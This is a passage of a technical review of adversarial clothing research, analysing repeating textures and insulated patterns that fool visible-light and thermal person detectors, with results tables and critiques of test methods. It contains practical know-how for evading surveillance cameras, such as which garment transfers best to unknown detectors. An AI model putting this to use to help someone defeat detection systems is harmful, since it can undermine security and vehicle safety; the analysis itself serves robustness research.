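If every cell contributes equally to the output, each accounts for 324/9 = 36 pixels in each direction. The printed pattern then repeats every 4 × 36 = 144 pixels, and a piece spans 2.25 periods. The exact period depends on how the layers enlarge the grid. For example, five doublings would give 32 pixels per cell and a period of 128 pixels, so a piece would span 2.53 periods. The remaining 36 pixels of the piece would come from how the layers treat their edges.

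Cropping in whole cells gives only 16 starting positions, while a real cut can start anywhere. This probably matters little, because any cut starts within half a cell (18 pixels) of one of these positions along each axis, and the piece shrinks when placed on a person. If it shrinks from 324 pixels to 45, as in the earlier sizing example, an 18-pixel offset becomes 2.5 pixels. The offset would be larger for somebody close to the camera. The random warps also shift the pattern slightly during optimization.

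The size of the pieces is a more serious limit. Every piece in stage two is more than two periods wide, so it always contains a complete tile. Stage two therefore makes the texture robust to where the cloth is cut, but only for pieces of one size. EoT varies the scale, but it enlarges or shrinks the whole piece, so the number of repeats stays the same. If a parked car hides most of the wearer, the camera may record less than one period. The optimization included no such case, though the texture might still work.

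#### Repetition breaks the theorem's assumption

The stage-one theorem assumes that all input cells are independent, but in a repeated tile, cells four places apart are copies of each other. Even if the 16 cells held fresh random numbers, the generator would receive a kind of input it never had in stage one. After optimization, the numbers are no longer random either.

Bergmann, Jetchev and Vollgraf (2017), in *Learning Texture Manifolds with the Periodic Spatial GAN*, describe the same trade-off in ordinary texture synthesis. A generator with independent inputs could not reproduce a honeycomb, because distant parts of its output were independent of each other. Adding regular waves to the input let it reproduce the pattern, but made the output "cyclostationary", meaning that its statistics vary with position and repeat with each period. Similarly, a cut from a repeating cloth can be reliably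 weaker at one point in the period than at another.

So the theorem supports the generator, but the strength of the finished cloth comes from direct optimization. The theorem matters less at this step because there are only 16 starting positions, and the program can visit all of them many times. But the program minimizes the average energy, so one position could be weak while the other 15 are strong. The evidence against such a weak position is the earlier test with shifted cuts.

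### What each part of the method contributes

Hu and colleagues also ran the random-cut test on YOLOv2 with simpler versions of TC-EGA, each missing some part of it. EGA uses the generator with random inputs and has no stage two. TCA and RCA have no generator and optimize pixels directly, using cuts of 150 by 150 pixels. TCA takes the cuts from a tile with joined edges, while RCA takes them from a fixed image two or six times as wide as the cut.

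The last column gives each method's drop in AP, relative to repeated random colours, as a share of the drop that the whole 2019 patch caused.

| Method | What the optimizer adjusts | Does the pattern repeat? | AP | Share of the 2019 patch's effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TC-EGA | Generator, then a 4 × 4 input tile | Yes | 0.362 | 98% |
| EGA | Generator only | No | 0.470 | 81% |
| RCA2× | Image of 300 × 300 pixels | No | 0.606 | 58% |
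| TCA | Tile of 300 × 300 pixels | Yes | 0.664 | 49% |
| RCA6× | Image of 900 × 900 pixels | No | 0.855 | 18% |

The generator appears to contribute the most. Without stage two it still reaches 0.470, better than any version that optimizes pixels, on cloth of any size and without repeating the pattern. RCA6× also makes a large pattern that does not repeat, but it does worse than side-by-side copies of the 2019 patch, which score 0.827. Hu and colleagues say this is because a large image is hard to optimize. Each cut covers only 1/36 of the 900-pixel image, so each step leaves most pixels unchanged. The generator uses the same weights at every position, so every training piece improves the whole cloth.

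Stage two then lowers AP from 0.470 to 0.362. The gain comes from the input, which EGA draws at random and TC-EGA optimizes, so it doesn't show that repeating patterns are stronger than non-repeating ones. A sheet of non-repeating cells might do as well or better if each cell were optimized as much, but that would take far more computation.

Some of the gap between TCA (0.664) and TC-EGA (0.362) must come from the size of the cut relative to the period, rather than from the generator. A cut in TCA is half a period wide and contains only a quarter of the tile, so every quarter has to work by itself. This is a much harder task than in TC-EGA, where each cut contains the whole tile several times over. A fairer comparison would keep the 150-pixel cuts but use pixel tiles about 67 pixels wide, which would give 2.25 periods per cut, as in TC-EGA.

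The same difference affects the comparison with the tiled 2019 patch, whose cuts may almost never have contained a complete copy. Cuts of the TC-EGA texture always contained at least one full period, so part of the improvement from 0.827 to 0.362 may come from its pattern repeating at shorter intervals.

A pixel tile with joined edges was less effective than a fixed image of the same size. The detector's AP was 0.664 against the tile (TCA) and 0.606 against the fixed image (RCA2×). One likely reason is that a cut half as wide as the fixed image nearly always includes the pixels at the centre and hardly ever those at the corners, so the optimizer can concentrate on the middle. On the torus formed by joining the tile's edges, there is no middle, and every pixel appears in exactly a quarter of all possible cuts. But the fixed image cannot cover a garment without seams, while the tile can cover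 one of any size. The 0.058 difference in AP is small compared with that advantage.

### How much peak strength is lost

TC-EGA scored 0.362 at a random position, and the intact 2019 patch scored 0.352. This difference of 0.010 is smaller than the 0.026 gap between the 2019 patch and its remake. On this test, then, cloth that can be cut anywhere is about as effective as a patch that must stay whole.

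But the 2019 patch is a modest benchmark for peak strength. Thys and colleagues made it with an older procedure that had no generator and no model of wrinkles, so AdvTexture's better training could have made up for any strength lost to repetition. We still need a comparison with a single whole patch made with the TC-EGA generator. One could let the optimizer adjust all 81 cells of a 9 by 9 grid independently, paste the resulting piece uncut, and measure how far its AP falls below 0.362. That difference would show how much strength is lost by making the pattern repeat and tolerate cutting.

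The results for other detectors lack even a comparison with an old patch. Hu and colleagues made a separate texture for each of three more models, and random cuts lowered AP from 1.0 to 0.419 for Faster R-CNN, 0.492 for Mask R-CNN (a related model that also outlines each object) and 0.511 for YOLOv3. Either these detectors are harder to fool or the method suits them less well. Training can make Faster R-CNN harder still to fool, as *PBCAT* (2025) reports a version trained to withstand such attacks that keeps an AP of 0.602 against AdvTexture.

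Using a single tile was a simplification. Wang and colleagues later built a garment's pattern from many tiles, each with its own adjustable parameters, which gives the optimizer more freedom than 16 cells repeated across the whole cloth.

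## AdvTexture clothes worn in front of a camera

The AdvTexture results described so far come from flat pieces of the pattern pasted onto photographs. To test the texture as clothing, Hu and colleagues printed it on polyester and had a professional tailor make T-shirts, skirts and dresses from the cloth. Three people wore the garments in the same filmed test as the tiled shirts, turning slowly two metres from a camera in a laboratory and on a brick walkway outdoors. The researchers took 32 frames from each video, or 192 per garment, and marked the person in every frame by hand.

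With 32 frames per turn, the frames are about 11 degrees apart. The score at any one angle therefore comes from only six frames (three people in two places), so it is less reliable than the average over a whole turn.

The camera stood 1.38 metres above the ground, roughly level with the wearer's chest. Security cameras usually look down from higher up. *AdvSerial* (2026), a study of attacks on cameras mounted on infrastructure, placed its cameras 3 metres up indoors and 5 metres up outdoors. From those heights, a camera records more of the head and shoulders, and the shirt front looks shorter. The 2022 films do not include this view.

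### Front, back and side

Against YOLOv2, the AdvTexture T-shirt had an mASR of about 1.0 from directly in front and directly behind. At those angles, the detector almost never produced a matching box with a confidence above 0.1, the lowest threshold. Over the full turn, its mASR was 0.743. AdvTexture beat the tiled versions of older patches at nearly every angle, and their mASR was almost always below 0.5.

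The shirt was weakest near 90 and 270 degrees, when the wearer stood side-on. Hu and colleagues attribute this to the smaller area of cloth that the camera captures. A torso 36 cm wide and 22 cm deep is about 40% narrower from the side, and the wearer's arm hides much of the cloth still in view. Toroidal cropping makes every piece of the cloth effective, but it does not increase the area visible to the camera.

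The control, a T-shirt printed with repeated random colours, had an mASR of 0.087. That score could come entirely from the strictest confidence threshold, 0.9. If YOLOv2 gave a person a confidence of 0.85 in every frame, the attack would count as successful only at that threshold, and the mASR would be 1/9, or 0.11. The control's score therefore does not mean that YOLOv2 missed the wearer in 9% of frames at an ordinary threshold.

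### T-shirt, skirt and dress

The dress had an mASR of 0.893, the T-shirt 0.771 and the skirt only 0.287, compared with 0.092 for the random print.

The T-shirt's score here is higher than the 0.743 in the rest of the paper, probably because the garment comparison used only the indoor videos. Hu and colleagues do not say that they left out the outdoor frames, but the score matches the T-shirt's indoor score of 0.771 to three decimal places. The T-shirt scored 0.714 outdoors, and the average of the indoor and outdoor scores is 0.743. If the comparison used only indoor videos, each garment's score comes from 96 frames.

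They explain the ranking by area, since a larger garment puts more of the texture in front of the camera. That fits the dress, which covers both the chest and the hips. Area explains the skirt's result less fully, because a skirt may have nearly as much cloth as a T-shirt but leaves the head, shoulders and chest in plain view. The detector may rely more on the upper body. When Hu, Kung and colleagues moved their patch away from its usual place on the body, it also became less effective. The garment test changed area and position together, so it can't separate their effects. Comparing a skirt and a T-shirt with the same visible area would be a better test.

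The test supports the main practical promise of a repeating texture, which is that the cloth works wherever it is cut. One printed cloth supplied three garments of different shapes, with no new optimization for any of them. But its effectiveness depended on where it was worn, and the skirt alone had about a third of the T-shirt's mASR.

### From seven metres to forty

Hu and colleagues filmed the YOLOv2 T-shirt again at seven distances, with 192 frames at each. Its mASR was 0.791 at 1.6 metres and 0.257 at 7 metres, where the shirt covers about a nineteenth as many pixels. A camera mounted 5 metres up is always at least about 3.7 metres from a chest 1.3 metres above the ground, so it never films the shirt across much of the range where the shirt works best.

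Patterns that don't repeat can also have a short range. In *Physically Realizable Natural-Looking Clothing Textures Evade Person Detectors via 3D Modeling*, Hu, Chu and colleagues (2023) tested a camouflage print fitted to the garment and report that its ASR stayed above 61.5% at distances under 4 metres.

In 2024 Cheng, Hu and colleagues, in *Full-Distance Evasion of Pedestrian Detectors in the Physical World*, argued that the main fault lies in how researchers simulate distance. The usual program simply shrinks the pattern to fit a smaller person, but a real camera also changes its colours and blurs it. Light scattered by the air shifts a distant object's colour towards that of the sky:

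$$I_d = I\,e^{-\beta d} + S\,(1-e^{-\beta d})$$

Here $I$ is the object's own colour, $S$ the sky's, $d$ the distance and $\beta$ a number that grows as the air gets hazier. On a misty day with $\beta = 0.002$ per metre, a shirt 40 metres away would take 8% of its apparent colour from the sky.

The blur comes from the filter in front of the camera's sensor and from the sensor itself, which averages all the light falling on each pixel. It spans the same number of pixels at any distance, but the person's image shrinks as they move away. Suppose the blur is 2 pixels wide and a person 1.75 metres tall is 400 pixels tall in the image at 4 metres. The blur then covers less than 1 cm of the shirt. At 40 metres, the same person is 40 pixels tall and the blur covers nearly 9 cm.

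This limits a repeating texture in a way that it doesn't limit a single large design. A pattern with a period of 10 cm has no variation on a scale larger than 10 cm, so once the blur is much wider than the period, the cloth appears as a flat patch of its average colour. A shorter period makes the camera more likely to capture a whole tile, as the earlier window calculation showed, but it also makes the pattern disappear at a shorter distance.

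#### Making one pattern work near and far

Cheng and colleagues built a converter that makes a close-up image look like a photograph taken from farther away. It models the effects of the air, the camera's blur and its automatic adjustments to contrast and colour. Because it follows the physics, it has only 15 parameters to learn. They trained it on 45 printed images photographed at seven distances over five days. On test images, its error stayed at about 0.11 across all distances, while the error from simply shrinking the image rose from about 0.11 to 0.16.

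Optimizing through the converter revealed that improving the pattern at one distance could make it less effective at another. Nearby, both coarse shapes and fine details can influence the detector, but from far away only the coarse shapes can. The conflict arises when the coarse shapes that work best nearby differ from those that work far away. Cheng and colleagues therefore optimized mainly on distant images first, then mainly on close ones, with a penalty for changing the coarse shapes already found. They also used smaller crops of the pattern for the close images, which made it harder for those images to change the overall design.

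They printed the results as patches on sheets of paper 72 by 50 cm and photographed people holding them at seven distances from 3.5 to 41 metres. Against YOLOv5, the average ASR was 22% with neither improvement, 65% with the converter and 74% with both. Using stronger random changes in colour and noise during optimization did not help. The ASR was 10% with changes three times as strong as usual and 8% with changes ten times as strong. EoT therefore helps only if its random changes resemble what the camera does.

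Success varied widely with distance. In a second set of photographs, the paper patch succeeded in 39% of images at 5 metres and 41% at 9 metres, but in at least 93% between 15 and 28 metres. The 76% average for that set includes a 100% success rate at 50 metres, where YOLOv5 also missed people without a patch in 98% of images.

For clothes, the researchers tiled the pattern three times in each direction before cropping it, so the pattern repeats on these clothes too. They compared the clothes with ones made by TCA, the version of toroidal cropping that optimizes pixels directly, because they found TCA stronger than the full TC-EGA method against YOLOv5. Hu and colleagues found the opposite against YOLOv2, so the generator's advantage may not hold for every detector.

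Both outfits included a shirt and trousers. From the front and back, the ASR averaged over 3.5 to 41 metres was 76% for the full-distance clothes and 37% for the TCA clothes. From the side, the full-distance clothes reached 61%, 15 points more than the TCA clothes. Ordinary clothes and a random print scored near zero in all these views. Repeating textures can therefore work at long range if the optimization accounts for camera blur. Their range is still limited, however, and beyond 41 metres most of the detectors found fewer than 60% of people even in normal clothes.

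Two papers from 2026 continue the work on range. *Physical Adversarial Clothing Evades Visible-Thermal Detectors via Non-Overlapping RGB-T Pattern* reports successful attacks from all sides at distances between 2.5 and 20 metres, and attributes this to using 3D models instead of flat pasting. *Robust adversarial patch for object detection* addresses both patches blurred by distance and patches too close to fit in the picture. It uses a self-similar design, in which the parts resemble the whole. An ordinary repeating pattern shows the same tile at many positions, and a self-similar one also shows similar shapes at several sizes.

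### Four detectors and one halved image

The AdvTexture T-shirt scored 0.743 against YOLOv2. Hu and colleagues also optimized a separate texture for each of three other detectors and had a T-shirt made from each. These shirts, filmed in the same way, scored 0.701 against YOLOv3, 0.930 against Faster R-CNN and 0.855 against Mask R-CNN. The random print scored 0.000 against all three. Scores differed only moderately between indoor and outdoor settings. The shirts for YOLOv2 and YOLOv3 did somewhat better indoors, and the two R-CNN shirts did slightly better outdoors. The largest gap was for YOLOv3, with 0.764 indoors and 0.638 outdoors.

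YOLOv2 was the easiest of the four detectors to fool in the earlier test on photographs, but Faster R-CNN was the easiest on film. The two tests use different scores, and a shirt covers the body differently from a digitally pasted square, so the ranking from photographs was a poor guide to how the clothes would perform.

A further qualification to the YOLOv3 figure is that Hu and colleagues halved the width and height of the video frames before running the detector. YOLOv3 has three output branches, for large, medium and small boxes. In the training photographs, the medium branch produced 62.8% of the boxes at a confidence threshold of 0.5, so training probably optimized the texture mostly to suppress that branch. A person two metres from the camera appeared too large for the medium branch, but halving the frames brought the person back into its range.

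In pixels, this is like moving the wearer from 2 metres to 4. The 0.701 therefore shows that the texture works when the person is roughly the right size in the image, but not that the shirt works at 2 metres against an unmodified YOLOv3 system. Hu and colleagues give no score for the full-size frames. A texture can thus fail close to the camera, as well as far away, if few people in its training photographs appeared that large.

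### Wearing the wrong shirt for the camera

Hu and colleagues also ran every shirt's video through the other detectors, as well as RetinaNet and Cascade Mask R-CNN, for which they had made no shirt. The table gives the mASR for each combination of shirt and detector.

| Detector used by the camera | YOLOv2 shirt | YOLOv3 shirt | Faster R-CNN shirt | Mask R-CNN shirt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv2 | 0.743 | 0.518 | 0.617 | 0.547 |
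| YOLOv3 | 0.526 | 0.701 | 0.237 | 0.359 |
| Faster R-CNN | 0.000 | 0.014 | 0.930 | 0.873 |
| Mask R-CNN | 0.000 | 0.037 | 0.848 | 0.855 |
| RetinaNet | 0.182 | 0.453 | 0.900 | 0.838 |
| Cascade Mask R-CNN | 0.000 | 0.009 | 0.695 | 0.575 |

The YOLO shirts had almost no effect on the R-CNN models. Against Faster R-CNN, the YOLOv2 shirt did about as well as the random print. The R-CNN shirts transferred much better, even to YOLOv2, where the Faster R-CNN shirt (0.617) did better than the one made for YOLOv3 (0.518). The Faster R-CNN shirt averages 0.66 over the five detectors it wasn't made for, while the YOLOv2 shirt averages 0.14 over its own five. A shirt made for one of the R-CNN models is therefore the better choice for somebody who doesn't know which detector a camera uses. The Mask R-CNN shirt averages slightly less than the Faster R-CNN one, at 0.64, but its worst result is better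 (0.359 against 0.237).

High transfer within a family of detectors is weaker evidence than it appears. Mask R-CNN extends Faster R-CNN, and Cascade Mask R-CNN extends the same design further. RetinaNet works in a single pass, as YOLO does, but it commonly extracts image features with the same kind of network as the R-CNN models, which may be why the Faster R-CNN shirt reached 0.900 against it.

Hu and colleagues suggested optimizing against several detectors at once. Cheng and colleagues later did this with their paper patch, using two versions of Mask R-CNN with very different networks. The patch averaged at least 75% against five detectors not used in its optimization. It scored 79% against YOLOv5, compared with 74% for the patch made for YOLOv5 alone. The patch was a flat sheet facing the camera, so cloth with a repeating texture might not gain as much from this approach.

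Physical attacks may not transfer well in general. *PADetBench* (2024), a benchmark that compares physical attacks on object detectors under shared conditions, reports that attacks on person detection typically had a success rate below 20%, with wide differences between detectors.

### When a badly placed box counts as a miss

All the filmed AdvTexture scores use a minimum IoU of 0.5. In 2023 Hu, Chu and colleagues, a team that included several of AdvTexture's creators, showed how much this choice can affect the results. They covered a 3D person's T-shirt and trousers with AdvTexture or tiled versions of older patches, rendered the figure from 37 directions, placed it on photographs of real scenes and ran Faster R-CNN on the images. They counted an attack as successful if no box with a confidence of at least 0.5 reached the minimum IoU.

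| Pattern | ASR at IoU 0.5 | ASR at IoU 0.3 | ASR at IoU 0.1 | ASR at IoU 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvTexture | 99.98% | 87.05% | 21.73% | 1.44% |
| AdvPatch, tiled | 85.97% | 75.80% | 72.27% | 69.33% |
| NatPatch, tiled | 67.40% | 45.41% | 43.66% | 42.47% |
| Random colours | 0.17% | 0.13% | 0.13% | 0.13% |

AdvTexture looks almost perfect at the usual IoU threshold, but at 0.1 it does worse than either tiled patch. Subtracting neighbouring columns shows that the best-fitting confident box had an IoU between 0.1 and 0.3 in 65% of the AdvTexture images, and between 0.01 and 0.1 in another 20%. Only 1.44% of the images had no confident box that meaningfully overlapped the person. AdvTexture succeeded in this test mostly by making the detector misplace or missize its box. The camouflage print that Hu, Chu and colleagues were proposing kept an ASR above 95% at all four thresholds.

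An attack can count as successful even when the detector finds the person, if the box it draws is too large. Suppose the person's true box is 100 pixels wide and 200 high, an area of 20,000 pixels. The detector draws a box 250 pixels wide and 400 high around the person and a stretch of pavement, and labels it "person" with a confidence of 0.9. This box covers 100,000 pixels and contains the whole true box, so the IoU is 20,000/100,000, or 0.2. With a minimum IoU of 0.5 or 0.3, the image counts as a successful attack, although the detector reported a person in the right place. With a minimum of 0.1, it counts as a failed attack.

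A box that is too small can also have an IoU of 0.2. For example, a box of 50 by 80 pixels on the wearer's chest covers 4,000 of the 20,000 pixels. Hu, Chu and colleagues warn about very large boxes in their main text, and their examples of earlier patterns show boxes inside the outline of the person.

Cheng and colleagues found a cause for some of the small boxes. Against YOLOv5, the ASR of their full-distance clothes fell from 76% at an IoU of 0.5 to 39% at 0.1, because the print contained small, abstract human-like shapes and the detector drew boxes around them. Their clothes for two other detectors had no such shapes, and the ASR hardly changed (from 71% to 68% and from 73% to 69%). On repeating cloth, a human-like shape in the tile appears in every copy, so it has many chances to trigger a box.

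The 2023 test used a rendered figure in a full outfit and a single detector, while the 2022 films show real people in T-shirts, so its results cannot be used to work out what the films would score at a lower IoU. But they cast most doubt on the highest filmed score, the 0.930 against Faster R-CNN, and on the good transfer of that shirt. They give less reason to doubt the YOLOv2 figure, since the 2023 comparison did not include YOLOv2 textures. Rerunning the detectors on the 2022 frames and counting the boxes at an IoU of 0.1 would show whether these doubts are justified.

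The right IoU threshold depends on what the camera is for. An alarm in an empty warehouse should go off if the detector reports a person anywhere in the picture, so even a threshold of 0.01 may be too strict for testing clothes against it. In a crowd, a low threshold can make the clothes seem less effective than they are. If two people with boxes 100 pixels wide stand 70 pixels apart, their boxes have an IoU of 0.18, so a threshold of 0.1 would count the neighbour's box as a detection of the wearer. A threshold of 0.5 avoids this error, so it suits photographs of several people, such as the Inria set. It also suits systems that need the person's size and position. If a car estimates distance from the height of the box, a small box on the chest could make a pedestrian appear much farther away.

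For their own tests with one person in the picture, Hu, Chu and colleagues chose an IoU threshold of 0.1, because they thought 0.01 could let stray boxes count as detections. Others have kept the older threshold of 0.5. *AdvSerial* still counts every box with an IoU of 0.5 or less as a detector failure, although it is about surveillance.

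## A repeated heat-insulating pattern against infrared cameras

A printed pattern such as AdvTexture barely shows up in images from thermal cameras, which cars and security systems use in darkness and fog. *Infrared Invisible Clothing* (Zhu, Hu and colleagues, 2022) therefore uses a repeating pattern made of insulation instead of ink. The Tsinghua University group, which included four of AdvTexture's six creators, covered cloth with insulated squares arranged like a QR code. They wanted a flat cloth that a tailor could turn into any garment.

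### What a thermal camera records

An ordinary camera records the light that a shirt reflects. A thermal camera records radiation that the shirt itself emits, at wavelengths of 8 to 14 micrometres, as Chen, Zheng and colleagues explain in *AdvDyn* (2026), a study of infrared patches that can change their pattern. The image has one grey value per pixel and no colour. Over all wavelengths, the power that a surface emits per unit of area is

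$$M=\varepsilon\,\sigma\,T^4$$

Here $T$ is the absolute temperature of the surface, $\sigma$ is a constant and $\varepsilon$ is the emissivity, a number between 0 and 1 that depends on the material. A surface that cools from 33 °C to 27 °C emits about 8% less radiation. Two kinds of material can therefore make part of a garment look dark. Insulation keeps body heat from reaching the outer surface, and a low-emissivity material, such as aluminium film, emits little even when warm.

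The pattern is a grid of zeros and ones because each square of cloth either has insulation behind it or does not. Intermediate values would require several thicknesses of material, whereas a printer can produce millions of colours. Gumbel-softmax handles such binary choices, and Chen and colleagues use it for their own binary patch.

The contrast between the two values strongly affects how well the pattern works. Chen and colleagues varied the grey level of their patch and found that it succeeded in 82% of images when black, but in 35% at a grey of 0.6, close to the surrounding grey of about 0.7. A poor insulator would reduce this contrast and so weaken even a well-chosen pattern.

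### Cutting pieces from a repeating cloth

The optimization in *Infrared Invisible Clothing* imitates how tailors cut pieces from cloth printed with a repeating pattern. It repeats a tile of 20 by 20 cells five times in each direction to make a sheet of 100 by 100 cells. The program then cuts out a random piece 10 to 30 cells wide, which may cross the joins between tiles, as in toroidal cropping. It warps the piece with TPS, applies the random changes of EoT and pastes the result onto a person in a thermal image. Finally, it runs YOLOv3 on the image and uses the gradient of the score to adjust the tile.

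This pipeline has no generator. The tile has only 400 cells, while TCA, the version of AdvTexture that optimized pixels directly, adjusted 270,000 numbers. But 400 cells still allow about $10^{120}$ different tiles, which is too many to try.

The pieces are between half a period and one and a half periods wide. If they are square and every width is equally likely, only about 4% of them contain a complete tile, by the earlier window calculation. The smallest pieces contain a quarter of the tile's cells and can start anywhere in the tile, so a pattern that depends on one shape would fail on most small pieces. The optimizer has to find a pattern in which every neighbourhood lowers the detector's score, including neighbourhoods that run across a join.

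This requirement is harder than the one in AdvTexture's second stage and closer to the case of a half-hidden wearer. If the program stretches each piece to the same size on the person, the cells of a 10-cell piece appear three times as wide as those of a 30-cell piece, so the pattern must also work at several scales.

Insulation costs money and makes the wearer hot, so the optimization also penalizes each insulated cell. Raising the penalty reduced the insulated share of the tile from 52.0% to 44.3%, which is about 15% less insulation. The attack became only slightly weaker, lowering AP by 87.2 percentage points instead of 89.2.

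### How fine the tile should be

The researchers took YOLOv3's own boxes on the unaltered images as the correct answers, so AP started at 100%. They repeated the optimization with coarser and finer tiles:

| Cells along each side of the tile | Drop in AP (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| 10 | 64.9 |
| 20 | 87.7 |
| 30 | 85.6 |
| 40 | 83.6 |
| 50 | 83.4 |

A 10 by 10 tile is evidently too coarse. The slow decline above 20 is more surprising, because a 40 by 40 tile can reproduce any 20 by 20 pattern exactly by treating each 2 by 2 block of cells as one cell. If the tile and the cuts kept the same physical size, the best 40 by 40 tile must be at least as strong as the best 20 by 20 tile. The 4.1-point gap would then mean that the optimizer failed to find the best 40 by 40 tile.

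Chen and colleagues saw something similar with a single patch. A grid of 8 by 6 cells succeeded in 74.9% of images, while a coarser grid did about 7 points worse and a finer one about 18 points worse. They attribute this to local optima, which are patterns that no small change improves even though better ones exist. It is convenient that more cells don't help, because a garment like this has to be assembled by hand.

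### The aerogel garment on film

The group made the real garment with aerogel, a solid with so many tiny air-filled pores that it conducts very little heat. It insulated better than the other materials they tried and stayed stable over time. The materials cost under 50 dollars, but the group later put the labour at seven people over 15 days in *Physical Adversarial Examples for Person Detectors in Thermal Images* (Zhu, Huang and colleagues, 2026). They also acknowledged there that insulation stuck to the outside of clothing "looks strange". After the aerogel garment, the group tried flexible carbon-fibre heaters, which lowered YOLOv3's AP by 66.33% in *Hiding from infrared detectors in real world with adversarial clothes* (2023).

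They filmed the aerogel garment at 3, 5 and 7 metres and took 900 frames for each kind of clothing. The controls were a random pattern of insulated squares, a fully insulated garment and ordinary clothes.

| Clothing | Drop in AP, digital test | Drop in AP, filmed test |
|---|---|---|
| Optimized pattern | 87.7 | 64.6 |
| Random pattern | 57.9 | 28.3 |
| Fully insulated | 30.1 | 22.8 |
| Ordinary clothes | – | 4.0 |

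Full insulation hides more body heat than either pattern but has the weakest effect of the three on detection. A uniformly dark torso still has a torso's outline, and the head and legs remain bright.

#### How much of the effect comes from optimization

In the digital test, the random pattern lowered AP by two thirds as much as the optimized pattern. The equivalent control for visible light, a repeated pattern of random colours, had almost no effect, leaving YOLOv2's AP at 0.963. The difference may come from the training images. Ordinary photographs contain many striped and flowered shirts, while thermal street scenes show most people as fairly evenly bright figures, so any arrangement of cold squares is unusual. On these results, much of the drop comes from insulating about half the cloth in small pieces, and optimizing the pattern adds 29.8 points.

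Optimization accounts for 60% of the effect on film, compared with 34% in the digital test. Subtracting the 4.0 points for ordinary clothes leaves 60.6 points for the optimized garment, and the random garment achieves 24.3 of those. The random pattern also did only 5.5 points better than full insulation. It may have depended more on the sharp edges and strong contrast that digital pasting gives every pattern. The optimized tile had gone through thousands of simulated distortions.

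Several random garments would be better than one, because a single arrangement may happen to be unusually good or bad. Each garment took seven people 15 days, which probably explains why there was only one.

The QR-code pattern did much worse in an outside retest. Chen and colleagues tested it and several rivals against YOLOv5, confining each to the same small area of the body. The QR-code pattern had an attack success rate of 15.8%, against 5.4% for a random patch and 81.2% for their own design. They attribute its weakness to fine detail that blurs at long range. The smaller area probably matters as well, since the tile was meant to cover a garment. Their own patch's success rate rose from 46.8% to 89.4% when they enlarged it from 0.18 to 0.28 relative to the person. The retest suggests that the tile works poorly as a small patch, but gives little evidence of how well it works when repeated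 across a garment.

#### Angle, distance and other detectors

As with AdvTexture, the garment worked best from the front and back and worst from the side. Its ASR stayed above 0.8 between 3 and 7 metres and then fell. AP dropped by 64.6 points, which looks like a smaller effect but is compatible with the ASR result because AP has no fixed confidence threshold.

Thermal cameras have few pixels, which shortens the range at which the pattern works. On a camera with 640 pixels across a 45-degree view, each pixel covers about 1 cm at 8 metres, so an insulated square 6 cm wide spans about six pixels. At 20 metres the same square spans little more than two, and its edges merge with the warm cloth beside it.

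The background also affects how well a pattern works. Chen and colleagues made a fixed patch from aluminium foil and insulating tape that succeeded in 94% of indoor images and 82% of images in open country, but only 53% of images in the city. A version optimized for the city reached 80% there. A cloth with fixed insulation cannot switch between patterns, so tests in a single setting may overstate how well it works elsewhere.

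The group also optimized the tile against several detectors at once, which made it more effective against other detectors. The 2026 paper tests this more fully on a different garment.

### Fitting the insulation to a 3D body

By 2026 the group had stopped using a repeating tile. Zhu and colleagues argue that pasting the pattern flat leaves a large gap between the simulation and real clothes, and they optimize the pattern on a 3D model of a dressed person. They photographed real clothes with a thermal camera, by day and night, indoors and outdoors, and wrapped the images around the model. The pattern consists of 36 aerogel squares, each 6 cm wide, with 12 on the front, 12 on the back and 6 on each side. The optimizer adjusts only the position and angle of each square, for a total of 108 numbers.

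They fixed the squares inside a thin coat, so it looks ordinary to passers-by. They explain that infrared imaging penetrates the fabric, but a simpler explanation is that the aerogel keeps body heat away from the fabric over it, and the camera records that cooler fabric. The coat needs 0.13 square metres of aerogel, and more doesn't help. Increasing the number of squares from 36 to 60 lowered the digital attack success rate from 86.4% to 83.7%, which fits the weak result for full insulation.

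The researchers filmed eight volunteers at 3, 5 and 7 metres and analysed 6,000 frames. Against YOLOv9, the optimized coat had an ASR of 80.1% indoors and 76.9% outdoors. A coat with randomly placed squares reached 26.5% and 23.0%, and ordinary clothes 7.1% and 8.4%. The random coat had reached 38.2% in simulation, so here too the random control was much less effective on film. In a separate test at 5 metres, the optimized coat stayed above 77% at every angle. The pattern fades in weather above about 30 °C, because the aerogel is then nearly as warm as the wearer.

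These results can't show whether fitting the pattern to a body works better than repeating it, because the detector is newer, the score is different, and the researchers did not film the 2022 garment alongside the coat.

The coat works less well when partly covered, a weakness that a repeating tile is supposed to avoid. Crossing the arms lowered its ASR from 81.1% to 60.8% for people standing, because the arms covered the squares on the chest. Zhu and colleagues say that the attack weakens considerably under severe occlusion, since what remains visible differs too much from the pattern they optimized. The 2022 tile was optimized on pieces as small as a quarter of its area, so it might cope better. Filming people in both garments with their arms crossed would show whether it does.

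The simulation shifted the squares by at most half a centimetre, so it did not cover a coat in another size or one worn open. But a tailor could cut the 2022 cloth for either without a new optimization.

Optimizing against three detectors together (YOLOv9, Faster R-CNN and Deformable DETR) instead of one raised the coat's average digital ASR on nine other detectors from 40% to 75%. In filmed tests, the ASR rose from 19% to 57% against DINO and from 50% to 68% against YOLOv8. Each of the nine detectors is related to one of the three, so the result may not extend to detectors of an unrelated design. The single-detector version's 40% average is also barely above the 38% that randomly placed squares achieved against YOLOv9, so some of its apparent transfer may be the effect of cold squares in general.

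### Clothes for visible and thermal cameras together

Some systems combine an ordinary camera with a thermal one, so a garment has to defeat both. *Thermally Activated Dual-Modal Adversarial Clothing against AI Surveillance Systems* (2025) describes a black T-shirt that does this with a single patch on the chest. A heating pad warms the patch, and at about 30 °C the black dye over it turns transparent and reveals a printed pattern. The change takes under 50 seconds, and Long, Jiang and colleagues report a success rate above 80%. Like other single patches, though, it depends on the camera's viewpoint.

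*Physical Adversarial Clothing Evades Visible-Thermal Detectors via Non-Overlapping RGB-T Pattern*, from the Tsinghua group, covers a shirt and trousers. It divides the clothes into cells 25 mm wide, and each cell is either printed fabric or aluminium film 0.1 mm thick. Earlier clothing had transparent low-emissivity films over the print, which blocked 30% of the light. Keeping the materials apart avoids that loss but ties the two patterns together, because a cell with film has a fixed colour. For each cell $i$, the four values that the cameras record are

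$$X_i=p_i\,[r_i,g_i,b_i,t_{\text{body}}]+(1-p_i)\,[r,g,b,t]_{\text{film}}$$

The first three values in each bracket are red, green and blue, and the fourth is thermal brightness. The switch $p_i$ is 1 for fabric and 0 for film. Adjusting colours and switches together worked badly, because a colour that suits a half-fabric, half-film cell may be useless once the cell is all one material. At every step, the program therefore fixes a random 70% of the cells as either fabric or film and adjusts only their colours. It freezes the colours of the other 30% and adjusts their switches. Against a visible-light YOLOv11, this raised the digital ASR from 48.2% to 98.8%, while Gumbel-softmax reached 34.0%.

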